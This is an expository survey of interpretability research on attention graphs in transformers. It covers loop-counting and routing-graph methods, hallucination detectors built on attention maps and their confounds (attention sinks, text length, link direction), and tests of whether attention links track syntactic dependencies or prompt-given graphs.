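Methods that count loops usually ignore the direction of links. In BERT, two tokens can attend to each other, so these methods need a rule for combining the two weights. Kushnareva and colleagues join the tokens if either weight reaches the threshold, which amounts to using the larger one. Perez and Reinauer compared the larger weight, the smaller one, the mean and the product, and concluded that the choice isn't crucial. That holds for the grammar task, where the four options scored between 80.8% and 81.5% and a version that kept direction scored 80.7%. But on film reviews, the product reached 54 to 64% with a classifier designed for the grammar task, while the larger weight reached 89 to 91%.

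In a model with a causal mask, one of the two weights between any pair of tokens is always 0. Taking the smaller weight or the product therefore removes every link, so a method designed for BERT can fail completely in a decoder. Taking the mean halves every weight, and only taking the larger weight leaves the values unchanged.

Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026), in *HalluZig*, apply topological analysis to decoders and follow the graph from layer to layer. They average the heads of each layer and keep the largest 10% of the weights, after also trying 5, 20 and 30%. Then they connect the graphs $G_\ell$ of neighbouring layers through their union:

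$$G_\ell \subseteq G_\ell \cup G_{\ell+1} \supseteq G_{\ell+1}$$

Moving to the union adds the links that are new in the next layer, and moving on to $G_{\ell+1}$ removes the links that are absent from that layer. This method, zigzag persistence, records the layers in which each loop appears and disappears. Samaga and colleagues discard loops that last fewer than five layers and turn the remaining lifetimes into input for a classifier that detects false statements. They acknowledge that averaging may hide a strong signal that comes from a single head.

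They suggest that stable loops may reflect a coherent concept and that short-lived ones may reflect circular reasoning. The second suggestion is doubtful because the causal mask makes every link point from a later token to an earlier one, so following links within a layer can never lead back to the start. Loops exist only because the construction ignores direction. In the three-token map, token 3 attends to tokens 1 and 2, and token 2 attends to token 1, and these three links count as a loop.

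Sinks create many such loops. If every token has a link to the first one, those links alone connect the whole graph, and each further link adds one loop, so the number of loops equals the number of links that don't lead to the sink. How long the loops last would mostly depend on how long those other links stay among the top 10%. HalluZig's procedure has no step that removes sinks, so much of what it measures may be how many of these links there are and how long they stay.

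### A graph of routes to the answer

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, a paper from September 2026, build a graph for a different purpose. They look for the links that produce one particular answer and then block those links to see whether the answer suffers. Their links belong to individual heads, and each has the score

$$s = \alpha_{ij}\,\|v_j\|$$

which is the weight times the length of the value vector before the output matrix. The procedure needs one run of the model:

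1. Remove self-links and links to the sink at the start of the text.
2. Begin at the position where the model predicts the answer, and keep the 15 incoming links with the highest scores.
3. Move to the tokens that those links come from, and keep the top 15 incoming links of each.
4. Continue in this way for four hops in total.

The choices differ from those of the other graphs in almost every respect:

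| | Heads | Sinks | Cut | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kushnareva and colleagues | Apart | Kept | Many thresholds | With and without |
| Samaga and colleagues | Averaged | Kept | Top 10% of a map | Discarded |
| Frasca and colleagues | Apart, as a list on each link | Kept | Weight above 0.05 | Kept |
| Manvi and Tajreen | Apart | Removed | Top 15 per token | Kept |

Manvi and Tajreen don't mention requiring each hop back to lead to an earlier layer. Without that requirement, the graph could contain chains that information can't follow, such as a link in layer 10 feeding one in layer 3. The blocking test doesn't depend on this because it treats the links as a set.

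They used two tasks that researchers already understand well. One was induction, as in "The cat sat. The cat", which the model should continue with "sat". The other was to choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. They set the weights of the kept links to zero, rescaled the rest, and measured the drop in the score of the right word (for induction) or in its lead over the wrong name. Then they did the same with ten random sets containing equally many links. These are averages over 100 prompts:

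| Task | Model | Links kept | Drop, kept links | Drop, random links | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction | GPT-2 Small | 71 | 4.42 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Induction | GPT-2 Medium | 61 | 1.51 | 0.00 | 19 |
| Induction | Pythia-410M | 59 | 2.27 | 0.03 | 11 |
| Choosing a name | GPT-2 Small | 195 | 5.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Choosing a name | GPT-2 Medium | 192 | 3.06 | 0.01 | 12 |
| Choosing a name | Pythia-410M | 169 | 5.63 | 0.01 | 0 |

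A failure is a prompt on which blocking the kept links did no more damage than blocking random ones. The effects are large, since a drop of 5.30 in one name's lead over another divides the odds between them by about 200. The models therefore relied on the kept links as a group, although GPT-2 Medium's results on induction had a standard deviation (1.93) larger than their mean.

Manvi and Tajreen give three typical reasons for the failures. The search may follow a distracting token with a high score, or four hops may be too few to cover a longer route. Sometimes a link has a large weight but doesn't affect the answer.

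They also varied the settings for GPT-2 Small on induction. The method was unreliable at $k = 5$ but worked from $k = 10$ upwards. It failed with only late layers, while early layers alone recovered most of the difference between kept and random links. Including the length of the value vector helped only a little, and raw weights would have supported the same conclusion. This correction may matter less once the sink is removed, because weight and contribution differ most for sinks.

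In the induction graphs for GPT-2 Small, three known heads appeared almost every time, including previous-token and induction heads. Others from later layers appeared only sometimes, so the graph leaves out part of how the model does the task. Finding the links takes one run and testing them takes only about a dozen, while patching every head once takes 145. The evidence comes from models with at most about 400 million parameters and from tasks in which the model copies a word from the prompt. A direct attention link to the answer is especially likely to matter in these tasks.

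### What a weight-matched control would settle

Manvi and Tajreen admit a flaw in the comparison with random links. They draw the random links uniformly, and most links in a model have tiny weights. The kept links are chosen for their large weights, so blocking them removes far more attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 kept links have an average weight of 0.4 and 70 random links have an average of 0.02. Blocking the kept links would remove a total weight of 28, while blocking the random links would remove 1.4.

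The effect of blocking also grows faster than the weight, because blocking a single link of weight $\alpha$ changes a head's output in proportion to $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. That factor is 0.02 for a weight of 0.02, 0.67 for 0.4 and 9 for 0.9. Some of the difference between 4.42 and 0.09 would therefore appear even if it didn't matter which tokens the links joined. Manvi and Tajreen expect a weight-matched control to shrink the gap, but they haven't measured by how much.

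Such a control would block random links with as much weight as the kept ones. If blocking the kept links still did much more damage, the difference would have to depend at least partly on which tokens and heads they connect. If blocking either set did similar damage, the experiment would show only that disrupting a lot of attention harms the model.

*Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (2026) compared blocking attention across paragraphs to certain "hub" tokens with blocking random tokens. Blocking the same number of random tokens barely changed the paper's measure of structure, but the measure changed substantially when the random tokens accounted for as many blocked pairs as the hubs did. Using only the first control would have exaggerated how special the hubs are.

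The weight can be matched in more than one way. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) ablates learned features rather than links, and picks random features for comparison one by one until they account for as much of the internal vector's length as the features under study. In the invented example, matching the 70 kept links this way would take about 1,400 random ones. The total weights would be equal, but many small changes spread over the model may do less harm than a few large ones.

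A closer match would pair each kept link with another of similar weight in the same layer. Layers matter because the early ones produced most of the effect on induction, so random links from late layers make a weak comparison. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, applied this principle to whole heads in GPT-2 Small. The five most important heads for a copying task, chosen on one set of prompts and tested on another, had a much larger effect than 1,000 random selections, including selections matched by layer. For links, it is hard to find enough heavy ones that the search didn't already choose. Sinks would supply plenty, but removing them can ruin a model's predictions on any task, so the control should exclude them, as the kept set does.

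*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) comes closer to this standard, though it matches links by type rather than weight. It found a route of four attention links that accounted for about two thirds of an effect, and compared it with 1,000 random sets of four drawn from 32 plausible links. It then restricted the comparison to sets with the same types of link and the same destinations. The route still accounted for more of the effect than 99% of these sets did, and the typical matched set accounted for only 9%. At least one random set in the wider comparison accounted for more than the route, so the paper claims only that the route is unusually strong, not that it is the strongest.

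The strictest control for the routing graph would match links on the whole score, weight times vector length, so that only the search backwards from the answer differed. If the gap then disappeared, the model would still rely on the kept links, but simply listing the highest-scoring links, without building a graph, might turn up links that are just as damaging to remove.

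## What graph measures of attention pick up in hallucination detection

Researchers built several of the attention graphs described above to detect hallucinations, which are fluent, confident statements that are false or that the source text doesn't support. These researchers assume that a false answer can be detected from the shape of the graph. If the model has evidence for an answer, the answer's tokens should attend to that evidence; otherwise, their attention weight has to go elsewhere, such as to a sink or to the model's own earlier words.

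Detectors based on this idea work fairly well. But several of the measures hardly depend on which tokens the links in these graphs join, so the detectors' success may not mean that the links represent real relations between tokens.

### Three detectors

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, suspected that hallucinations occur when a bottleneck disturbs the flow of information between tokens. Mathematicians use a matrix called the Laplacian to study bottlenecks in graphs. Its eigenvalues, a set of numbers computed from the matrix, describe the shape of an undirected graph. For example, the second-smallest eigenvalue is close to zero when only a few weak links hold two halves of the graph together.

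Their method, LapEigvals, computes a Laplacian from each attention map $A$ of a text with $n$ tokens:

$$L = D - A, \qquad d_{jj} = \frac{1}{n-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{n} \alpha_{ij}$$

The matrix $D$ is diagonal, and its entry $d_{jj}$ is the average weight that token $j$ receives from the tokens that can attend to it. LapEigvals takes the largest eigenvalues of $L$ from every head in every layer and uses them to train a simple classifier on answers labelled true or false. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.89 on six sets of questions and three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen false answer as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

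Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, instead measure how far a response lies from its prompt. Their method, TOHA, is for prompts that include the source text for the answer. It works as follows for each head:

1. Define the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the attention weight between them.
2. Set every distance within the prompt to zero, so that the prompt acts as a single point.
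3. Find the shortest set of links that connects every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens.
4. Add up the lengths of these links and divide by the number of response tokens.

Suppose the first response token gives a weight of 0.6 to a word in the prompt. The second response token gives 0.5 to the first and no more than 0.1 to anything in the prompt. The two links have lengths of 0.4 and 0.5, and the score is their average, 0.45. TOHA averages this score over at most ten heads, chosen because their scores were higher for false answers than for true ones in a small labelled sample.

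With Mistral-7B, TOHA reached an AUROC of 0.96 on reading comprehension (SQuAD) and 0.89 on conversational questions (CoQA), but only 0.60 on news summaries. When Bazarova and colleagues kept the distances within the prompt instead of setting them to zero, the AUROC on CoQA fell from about 0.9 to 0.75 in one model and 0.60 in another.

HalluZig, the method that follows loops in the graph from layer to layer, also beat most of the methods that Samaga and colleagues compared it with. These are some of the AUROC values:

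| Texts | Model | HalluZig | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual passages (FAVA) | Llama-3-8B | 0.83 | 0.68 (LLM-Check, based on self-attention) |
| Summaries (RAGTruth) | Llama-2-7B | 0.73 | 0.54 (LLM-Check) |
| Questions (NQ-Open) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.75 (LapEigvals) |
| Questions (TruthfulQA) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.59 (LapEigvals) |

The HalluZig figures are the best of several runs with different random seeds, so they somewhat overstate its typical performance. The bottom row also depends heavily on the labels. LapEigvals scored 0.83 on the same questions with the same model in its original study. Samaga and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their own labels, which put 711 answers in one class and only 91 in the other.

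### The eigenvalues of a causal map

The causal mask makes every number above the diagonal of $A$ zero, and the same is true of $L$. The eigenvalues of such a triangular matrix are simply the numbers on its diagonal. LapEigvals uses this fact to save computation. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, point out what it implies. The diagonal of $D$ contains the sink scores, so each eigenvalue is

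$$\lambda_j = d_{jj} - \alpha_{jj} = \text{sink}_j - \alpha_{jj}$$

which is a token's sink score minus its attention to itself. For the three-token map from the first section, this gives:

| Token | Sink score | Attention to itself | Eigenvalue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The first token can attend only to itself, so its eigenvalue is its sink score minus 1, which is never above 0. The last token's eigenvalue is always 0. Because LapEigvals keeps only the largest eigenvalues, it may drop the first token even when that token is by far the strongest sink.

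In a causal map, a link between two different tokens affects these eigenvalues only by raising the average weight that one of the tokens receives, whereas in an undirected graph the eigenvalues depend on how all the links are arranged. The causal map's eigenvalues therefore don't measure bottlenecks in the usual sense.

In the LapEigvals study, Binkowski and colleagues also tested two simpler measures, the eigenvalues of $A$ and the logarithm of its determinant. By the same reasoning, the eigenvalues are the self-attention weights $\alpha_{jj}$, and the log-determinant is the sum of their logarithms. Neither measure depends on where a token's remaining weight goes. Yet classifiers trained on them had AUROCs of 0.843 and 0.842 on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, not far below the 0.889 of LapEigvals.

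### Different links with the same scores

A small example shows how much information the eigenvalues leave out. The two maps below have the same top two rows, but the large weights in the bottom two rows have changed places:

| Attending token | Map A | Map B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Token 2 | (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) |
| Token 3 | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0) |
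| Token 4 | (0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) |

In map A, the strongest link from token 3 goes to token 1 and the strongest link from token 4 goes to token 2. In map B, the two targets are swapped. If the tokens were "Oslo", "Rome", "Anna" and "Ben", map A would link Anna most strongly to Oslo, and map B would link Anna most strongly to Rome.

In both maps, the four tokens have sink scores of 0.65, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.10, and attend to themselves with weights of 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Both maps therefore have eigenvalues of −0.35, 0.13, −0.05 and 0.

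TOHA can't distinguish them either. If tokens 1 and 2 are the prompt, each response token is 0.4 away from it in both maps. HalluZig would find the same number of loops in each, whatever share of the links it keeps. Its result could change, though, if the links moved from one layer to the next. None of the three methods could detect from this map alone that a model had confused Anna's city with Ben's, but such a model would probably also compute different weights elsewhere, which might reveal the error.

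Reducing an attention map to its eigenvalues loses more information as the text gets longer. A map of 100 tokens has 4,950 weights that can vary independently, but only 100 eigenvalues. LapEigvals then sorts the eigenvalues by size, which also removes the link between each eigenvalue and its token.

### Using sink scores alone

If LapEigvals works because its eigenvalues contain sink scores, the sink scores should work alone. Binkowski and colleagues tested this with SinkProbe, which drops the self-attention term and gives a classifier the largest sink scores from each head. They used four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets of questions and mathematical problems. SinkProbe had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.90 and outperformed LapEigvals, TOHA's distance measure and four other methods in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset.

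Its lead over the next-best method was less than 0.015 in 21 of those 23 cases, which is often less than the variation between different splits of the data. The result still matters because SinkProbe's features ignore where each link comes from, and more elaborate graph measures rarely did better.

The tokens with the highest sink scores were mostly special markers, spaces, punctuation and words that introduce an answer. The top-ranked sink was nearly always in the prompt and was usually the marker at the start of the text. Lower-ranked sinks were more often in the response, and detection improved markedly when the classifier received two to five sinks per head instead of one. SinkProbe therefore detects false answers largely from how much attention goes to tokens with little content.

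Binkowski and colleagues argue that other detectors also depend on sinks, but only LapEigvals has an exact mathematical relation to the sink score. They note that in TOHA a heavy weight on a sink creates a short distance, so TOHA is likely to select links to sinks.

This fits the idea that heads put spare weight on sinks when no token is relevant. Bazarova and colleagues provide the most concrete evidence. Many of the heads that TOHA selects are among the model's 25 strongest copying (induction) heads, which attend to the first token when there is nothing to copy. In false answers, these heads often attended strongly to the first token. Averaging over only the four strongest copying heads, chosen without labelled answers, still gave an AUROC of 0.89 on CoQA with Llama-2-7B and 0.77 with Mistral-7B.

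However, TOHA's distance doesn't measure this fallback directly. The first token belongs to the prompt, so a weight of 0.9 on it produces a distance of 0.1, the same as a weight of 0.9 on the relevant sentence. False answers can get higher scores only if their strongest links are weaker overall. Perhaps the copying heads concentrate their weight less when they fall back on the first token than when they find a match, but this can't be confirmed from the score alone.

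### Do the important sinks have long value vectors?

Binkowski and colleagues also conclude that SinkProbe relies mainly on sinks with long value vectors. In each layer of Llama-3.2-3B, they compared how much the classifier relies on that layer's sink scores with how much the length of the attention output differs between false and true answers. On two datasets, both quantities peaked in the middle layers, though they diverged in some other layers.

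This evidence is indirect, because a head's output can become longer without any change in its value vectors. In the earlier example of cancellation, the output is much longer when the first token has 70% of the weight than when it has about 95%. Longer outputs in false answers could therefore mean that some heads put less weight on a sink with a short value vector. Measuring the sinks' value vectors would settle which explanation is right. Binkowski and colleagues say their result doesn't establish a cause, and finding one would require experiments that change the sinks.

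### Losing the direction of links

Some methods first average each map with its transpose, the same map with every link reversed. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, prove that the eigenvalues of the resulting symmetric map are the same whether one starts from the original or the reversed map. The same holds for singular values, another set of numbers that characterise a matrix. They call this orientation blindness. Their simplest example is a single link between two tokens:

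$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{T} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices have singular values 1 and 0, although the link runs from the second token to the first in $M$ and in the opposite direction in $M^T$.

A decoder can't produce a reversed map, because tokens would have to attend to later ones, but the problem also affects maps it can produce. Suppose that in one head, tokens 2, 3 and 4 each give a weight of 0.3 to token 1 and the rest to themselves, so token 1 acts as a sink. In another head, token 4 gives 0.3 to each of the three tokens before it, which attend only to themselves, so token 4 gathers information from the whole text. Without direction, each graph is a star with three equal arms, and its ordinary Laplacian has the eigenvalues 0, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.6.

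Measures with this limitation can still be useful. In *Geometry of Reason*, Noël (2026) averages attention maps with their transposes in this way and combines the resulting graph with the model's internal vectors to predict whether a mathematical proof is valid. Accuracy on unseen proofs ranged from 82.8% to 85.9% across seven models. Most of the valid proofs were written by people and the invalid ones by models, so the measure might have detected who wrote a proof. To test this, Noël corrupted 40 human proofs, and one of the measures rose on average from 0.331 to 0.378. Authorship therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but some corruptions deleted steps, which made the proofs shorter as well as wrong.

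Dahlem and colleagues count LapEigvals among the blind methods and describe its graph as symmetrised. This doesn't match the method's definition, which never averages an attention map with its transpose. LapEigvals can tell the two stars apart, since the first token's eigenvalue is −0.53 in the graph with the sink and −0.68 in the other. Dahlem and colleagues place TOHA outside their theorem because it doesn't use eigenvalues or singular values.

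### Controlling for text length

Dahlem and colleagues' results on text length are a more serious problem for these detectors. In HaluEval, a collection of true and false answers, most long answers are false and most short ones are true. A detector that uses only the length of the response has an AUROC of 0.96 on it, higher than almost any result above. Length alone reaches 0.74 on the medical questions of MedHallu and 0.56 on TruthfulQA.

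Attention graphs contain information about the length of a text even when attention is uniform. In that case, token $i$ gives itself a weight of $1/i$, so the average logarithm of the self-attention weights falls from −2.97 in a text of 50 tokens to −3.64 in one of 100. The number of loops in a graph depends on length even more strongly. If a method keeps the largest 10% of the links between different tokens and these links connect the whole text, the graph has about 400 loops for 100 tokens and about 1,800 for 200. A classifier could use either number to estimate the text's length.

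To control for answer length, Dahlem and colleagues compared only answers of similar length and removed any remaining linear relation between length and score. Length alone then had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance level. The AUROCs of the detectors they tested fell by up to 0.28.

The graph measures that Dahlem and colleagues proposed themselves still picked up some signal. On HaluEval, these measures scored 0.84 with the small model Pythia-160M and between 0.66 and 0.79 with newer models of up to 8 billion parameters. On the other two datasets, most results for the older models were between 0.53 and 0.63. These figures are slightly inflated, because Dahlem and colleagues used the labels to decide whether a high or a low value counted as a sign of a false answer. A measure with no information would therefore also tend to score a little above 0.5.

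They did not repeat the LapEigvals or TOHA experiments with this control. Their models also read ready-made answers, whereas the LapEigvals and SinkProbe studies used answers the models had written themselves. Length may be a weaker sign of whether those answers are true, so we can't simply subtract the drop of 0.28 from the earlier results. Nobody can tell how much of a detector's success comes from length without testing that detector with a similar control.

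### A useful detector is not evidence of meaning

As another control, Dahlem and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of the links matters. They compared each map with randomised versions in which the links between tokens are shuffled but each token receives the same total weight as before. Maps A and B above also differ only in how their links are arranged.

They applied this control to conductance, which is low when little weight crosses between two parts of the graph, and to the second-largest singular value. After the control, conductance had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.57, so it had mostly measured how much attention each token receives. The singular value kept an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80, so there is some information about false answers in which tokens the links join. That information may have nothing to do with meaning, since true and false answers could also differ in how far back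 their tokens attend.

The relation between conductance and truth also changed with the dataset. False answers tended to have low conductance on HaluEval but high conductance on MedHallu, so someone using conductance to detect hallucinations has to calibrate it for each kind of text.

A detector can be useful even if the attention links it measures aren't meaningful. As long as it reliably finds false answers in the texts where people use it, its signal can come from sinks, from copying heads with nothing to copy, or from anything else that correlates with errors. But a detector that relies on length will fail once false answers stop being longer than true ones.

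Showing that the links carry meaning requires evidence about particular links, with the controls for position and weight described earlier. A high AUROC is not enough, because a detector could score maps A and B correctly even if its output did not depend on whether the model had linked Anna to Oslo or to Rome.

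## Whether attention links match known relations in text

Researchers can test whether attention links represent real relations by using texts whose relations they already know. For example, linguists have marked the grammar of thousands of sentences, and a prompt can list the connections of a graph.

Tests of whether attention links match known relations in text can support claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that some head's largest weights match the relation. A stronger claim is that the match is better than position alone would produce and holds for new texts. The strongest claim is that the model uses the links, which requires changing them and observing the output.

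### Grammar in BERT's heads

In the sentence "The tired dog chased cats", "dog" is the subject of "chased", "cats" is its object and "tired" describes "dog". Each word except the main verb depends on exactly one other word, so these links, called dependencies, form a tree.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested whether BERT's attention heads link grammatically related words. They ran the smaller version of BERT, which has 144 heads, on newspaper sentences with marked dependencies. For each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction. For each relation, they compared the best head with the best rule based on a fixed distance, such as "the verb is two words before its object".

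Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a similar test on the larger BERT, which has 384 heads, using different sentences and ignoring the direction of the links. They also searched the heads of an untrained BERT. These are some of the accuracies in percent:

| Relation | Best head (Clark) | Fixed distance (Clark) | Best head (Htut) | Fixed distance (Htut) | Best untrained head (Htut) |
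| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verb and object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Noun and article | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Verb and subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Noun and adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Adverb and the word it modifies | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 11.8 |

The match for objects is impressive because it is more than twice as good as guessing the word at any fixed distance, and it appears in two models and two sets of sentences. For adjectives, a head that always attended to the next word would do nearly as well. For nouns that modify other nouns, as in "stock market", Clark and colleagues' best head scored 70.4% and the fixed-distance guess scored 70.2%, so that match is no evidence that the head tracks grammar.

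One head also did well at linking different mentions of the same person or thing. In 65% of cases, the head's largest weight from a mention went to an earlier mention of the same person or thing. Choosing the nearest mention was right in 27% of cases, choosing the nearest one with the same main word in 52%, and using a simple rule-based program in 69%.

No head recovered the grammar of whole sentences. Clark and colleagues' best head matched 34.5% of all dependencies, compared with 26.3% for assuming that every word depends on the next one. Htut and colleagues used the maximum spanning tree of each head's attention map to parse whole sentences. These trees were only slightly better than a chain linking each word to the next, even though only the trees were built from the correct main word.

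Information about syntactic dependencies is spread over many of BERT's heads. Clark and colleagues trained a classifier to predict dependencies from all 144 attention maps together, and it found 61% of them. It reached 77% when it could also use the words themselves to weight the heads. With maps from a BERT whose layers had random parameters, the same classifier reached only 30%. However, a classifier that used words and distances but no attention reached 58%, only slightly below the 61% from the maps alone.

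### Choosing the best of hundreds of heads

Each accuracy in the table is for the best of 144 or 384 heads. Among that many heads, one may match a relation by luck.

This effect is larger when there are fewer examples. Suppose that each of 384 heads independently finds the right word 10% of the time by chance. The best head will typically score about 13% with 1,000 examples of a relation, but about 30% with 27 examples.

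The second case is realistic. Htut and colleagues include clauses that act as subjects, as in "What she said surprised him". All their accuracies for this relation are multiples of 1/27, so they probably had only 27 examples. The best untrained head scored 22.2%, higher than for any other relation. Further training BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another raised its score from 48.1% to 63.0%, a difference of four examples if there were 27. Htut and colleagues conclude that this training helps with links between clauses. The score for adverbial clauses also rose, from 26.6% to 34.5%, which gives their conclusion some further support.

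Searching the heads of an untrained model is a good control for luck because it also picks the best score from the same number of heads. The untrained model's best heads scored between 11% and 22%, so luck cannot explain the 86% score for objects. But an untrained model has no positional heads, which attend to words at a fixed distance, so the comparison with fixed distances is also needed.

A better safeguard is to choose heads on one set of texts and test them on another, which neither study reports doing. The strong matches would almost certainly appear in the second set too, but where the best head beats a fixed-distance baseline by only a few points, part of the lead could come from selecting the best of many heads.

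### Testing whether models use grammatical links

Clark and colleagues wanted to know what a model had learned, and they considered a head that matches a grammatical relation important even if the model doesn't always use it for its predictions. Much of the later research also doesn't establish what models use for their predictions. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 studies of grammar in transformers and found that only 19% used interventions. BERT and its variants accounted for 58% of the results.

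*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) measures how well attention links match known relations in decoders. Since the causal mask leaves only one usable weight between any two words, the paper pairs each word with the one it shares the largest weight with, regardless of which of the two is attending. Early tokens tend to give larger weights than later ones, but correcting for this made little difference to the results.

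In the Pythia models, attention links suddenly began to match known relations in text after about 512 million tokens of training. Soon afterwards, the models improved sharply on BLiMP, a test of whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) found the same sequence in BERT. This order suggests that the links help the models with grammar, but another change during training could have caused both.

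Aoyama and Wilcox then trained two-layer versions of GPT-2 with a penalty on grammatical links:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in D(i)} \alpha_{ij}$$

Here $D(i)$ contains the words that have a dependency with word $i$. With the penalty, the match fell to almost zero by the end of training. The models also scored lower on BLiMP, and larger values of $\lambda$ lowered their scores more. This is evidence that small models learn grammar less well when they can't use these links. But words with a dependency are often neighbours, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words in general. A penalty on unrelated words at the same distances would show how much of the drop in BLiMP scores comes from that.

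A stronger match between attention links and known relations doesn't necessarily make a model better at grammar. Aoyama and Wilcox point out that *Sudden Drops in the Loss* found no significant correlation between the strength of this match and scores on the BLiMP grammar benchmark among 25 BERT models trained from different random starting points.

They also ablated heads one at a time to measure how well the models' predictions then fitted human reading times. Some correlations between a head's match with grammar and the effect of ablating it looked strong, but none of the 200 correlations they computed across models, training stages and texts (half of them for copying heads) remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, about ten of 200 would pass the usual 5% test by chance.

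The best evidence on use in larger decoders comes from *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026). They tested Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 1 and 12 billion. One kind of test sentence was "The man knows who the teacher liked", which is complete because "who" is the object of "liked". If "that" replaces "who", the sentence needs an object after "liked", such as "her".

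Kumon and Yanaka ran the model on both versions and patched the output of each head from one run into the other, then measured how far the prediction shifted between a full stop and "her". In the smallest Pythia model, three heads in the middle layers had most of the effect at the verb. The same heads mattered in seven constructions, including questions and relative clauses. The pattern was different for sentences that required knowing a country's capital, although the relevant words were a similar distance apart.

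The result also held for new vocabulary and new sentence templates. A method that learns which direction in a vector to swap worked on sentences like its training examples but failed on the new ones. When Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the three heads' outputs by up to 1.5, accuracy on BLiMP's sentences of this type improved or stayed the same, and the largest gains usually came at 1.5. Accuracy also rose for some sentences in which another noun separates a verb from its subject, so the heads may help process sentence structure more generally.

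These experiments show that the model uses the heads, including on new sentences. They don't show that it uses a particular attention link, because patching replaces a head's whole output, whichever token gets the most weight. To connect the two kinds of evidence, researchers would have to find heads whose links match a relation, block only those links on new sentences, and check whether grammatical accuracy falls. Geva and colleagues did something similar for the links between a question's subject and its answer.

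Attention may matter more for some relations than for others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units (2025)* looked for the parts of models that respond most strongly to grammar. Most of these parts were in feed-forward networks for agreement, such as between a subject and its verb, but in attention for relations that tend to span longer distances, such as between "who" and "liked".

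### Graphs written out in a prompt

A graph in a prompt is a cleaner test than grammar because its relations are explicit and the researcher can choose them freely. In *SLASH the Sink*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama and Qwen3 models questions about graphs written as lists of edges, such as "(0,1) (0,3) (2,3)". They sorted each list so that edges with the same first node were together.

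In some middle-layer heads, the attention map had a sawtooth pattern beneath a much stronger attention sink. Liu and colleagues compared the pattern with a table in which two tokens count as linked if they belong to edges with the same first node. They scored each head in three steps:

1. Keep as many of the head's largest weights as the table has links.
2. Fill small gaps between the remaining links.
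3. Multiply the share of the table's links that the result covers by the share of the other positions that it leaves empty.

The paper concludes that language models spontaneously reconstruct a graph's structure. It presents the match as attention maps without publishing the scores, so the size of the match is unknown. About 10 to 11% of attention weight in Llama-3.1-8B and 17 to 22% in Qwen3-8B went to neither the sink nor linked tokens.

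The conclusion is stronger than the evidence because sorting the edges puts linked tokens next to each other. Suppose a node has three edges of five tokens each, and a head spreads its weight equally over the five preceding tokens. For these 15 tokens, 80% of the weight goes to tokens that count as linked, although the head uses no information about the graph. The table also misses links that matter for reasoning. In the example above, node 3 connects nodes 0 and 2, but the tokens of "(0,3)" and "(2,3)" count as unrelated because the edges start from different nodes. The match therefore supports the weakest claim, that some heads' links resemble the table, but not that they resemble it more than position alone would explain.

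### Reducing the weight on the sink

Liu and colleagues also changed the attention weights while the models answered. If $\alpha_0$ is the weight on the sink, their method multiplies it by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 and shares the difference among the other tokens:

$$\alpha'_0 = \gamma\,\alpha_0, \qquad \alpha'_j = \alpha_j\left(1 + \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha_0}{1-\alpha_0}\right)$$

For example, if the sink has a weight of 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the sink's weight falls to 0.4 and every other weight triples. The value of $\gamma$ was chosen for each model and task on separate examples.

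Average accuracy on nine graph tasks rose from 17.4% to 36.7% in Qwen3-8B and from 28.2% to 35.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. It hardly changed in models that others had already trained on graph problems. The gains varied by task. Qwen3-8B's accuracy in detecting cycles rose from 39.5% to 90.5%, but the model still found no shortest paths.

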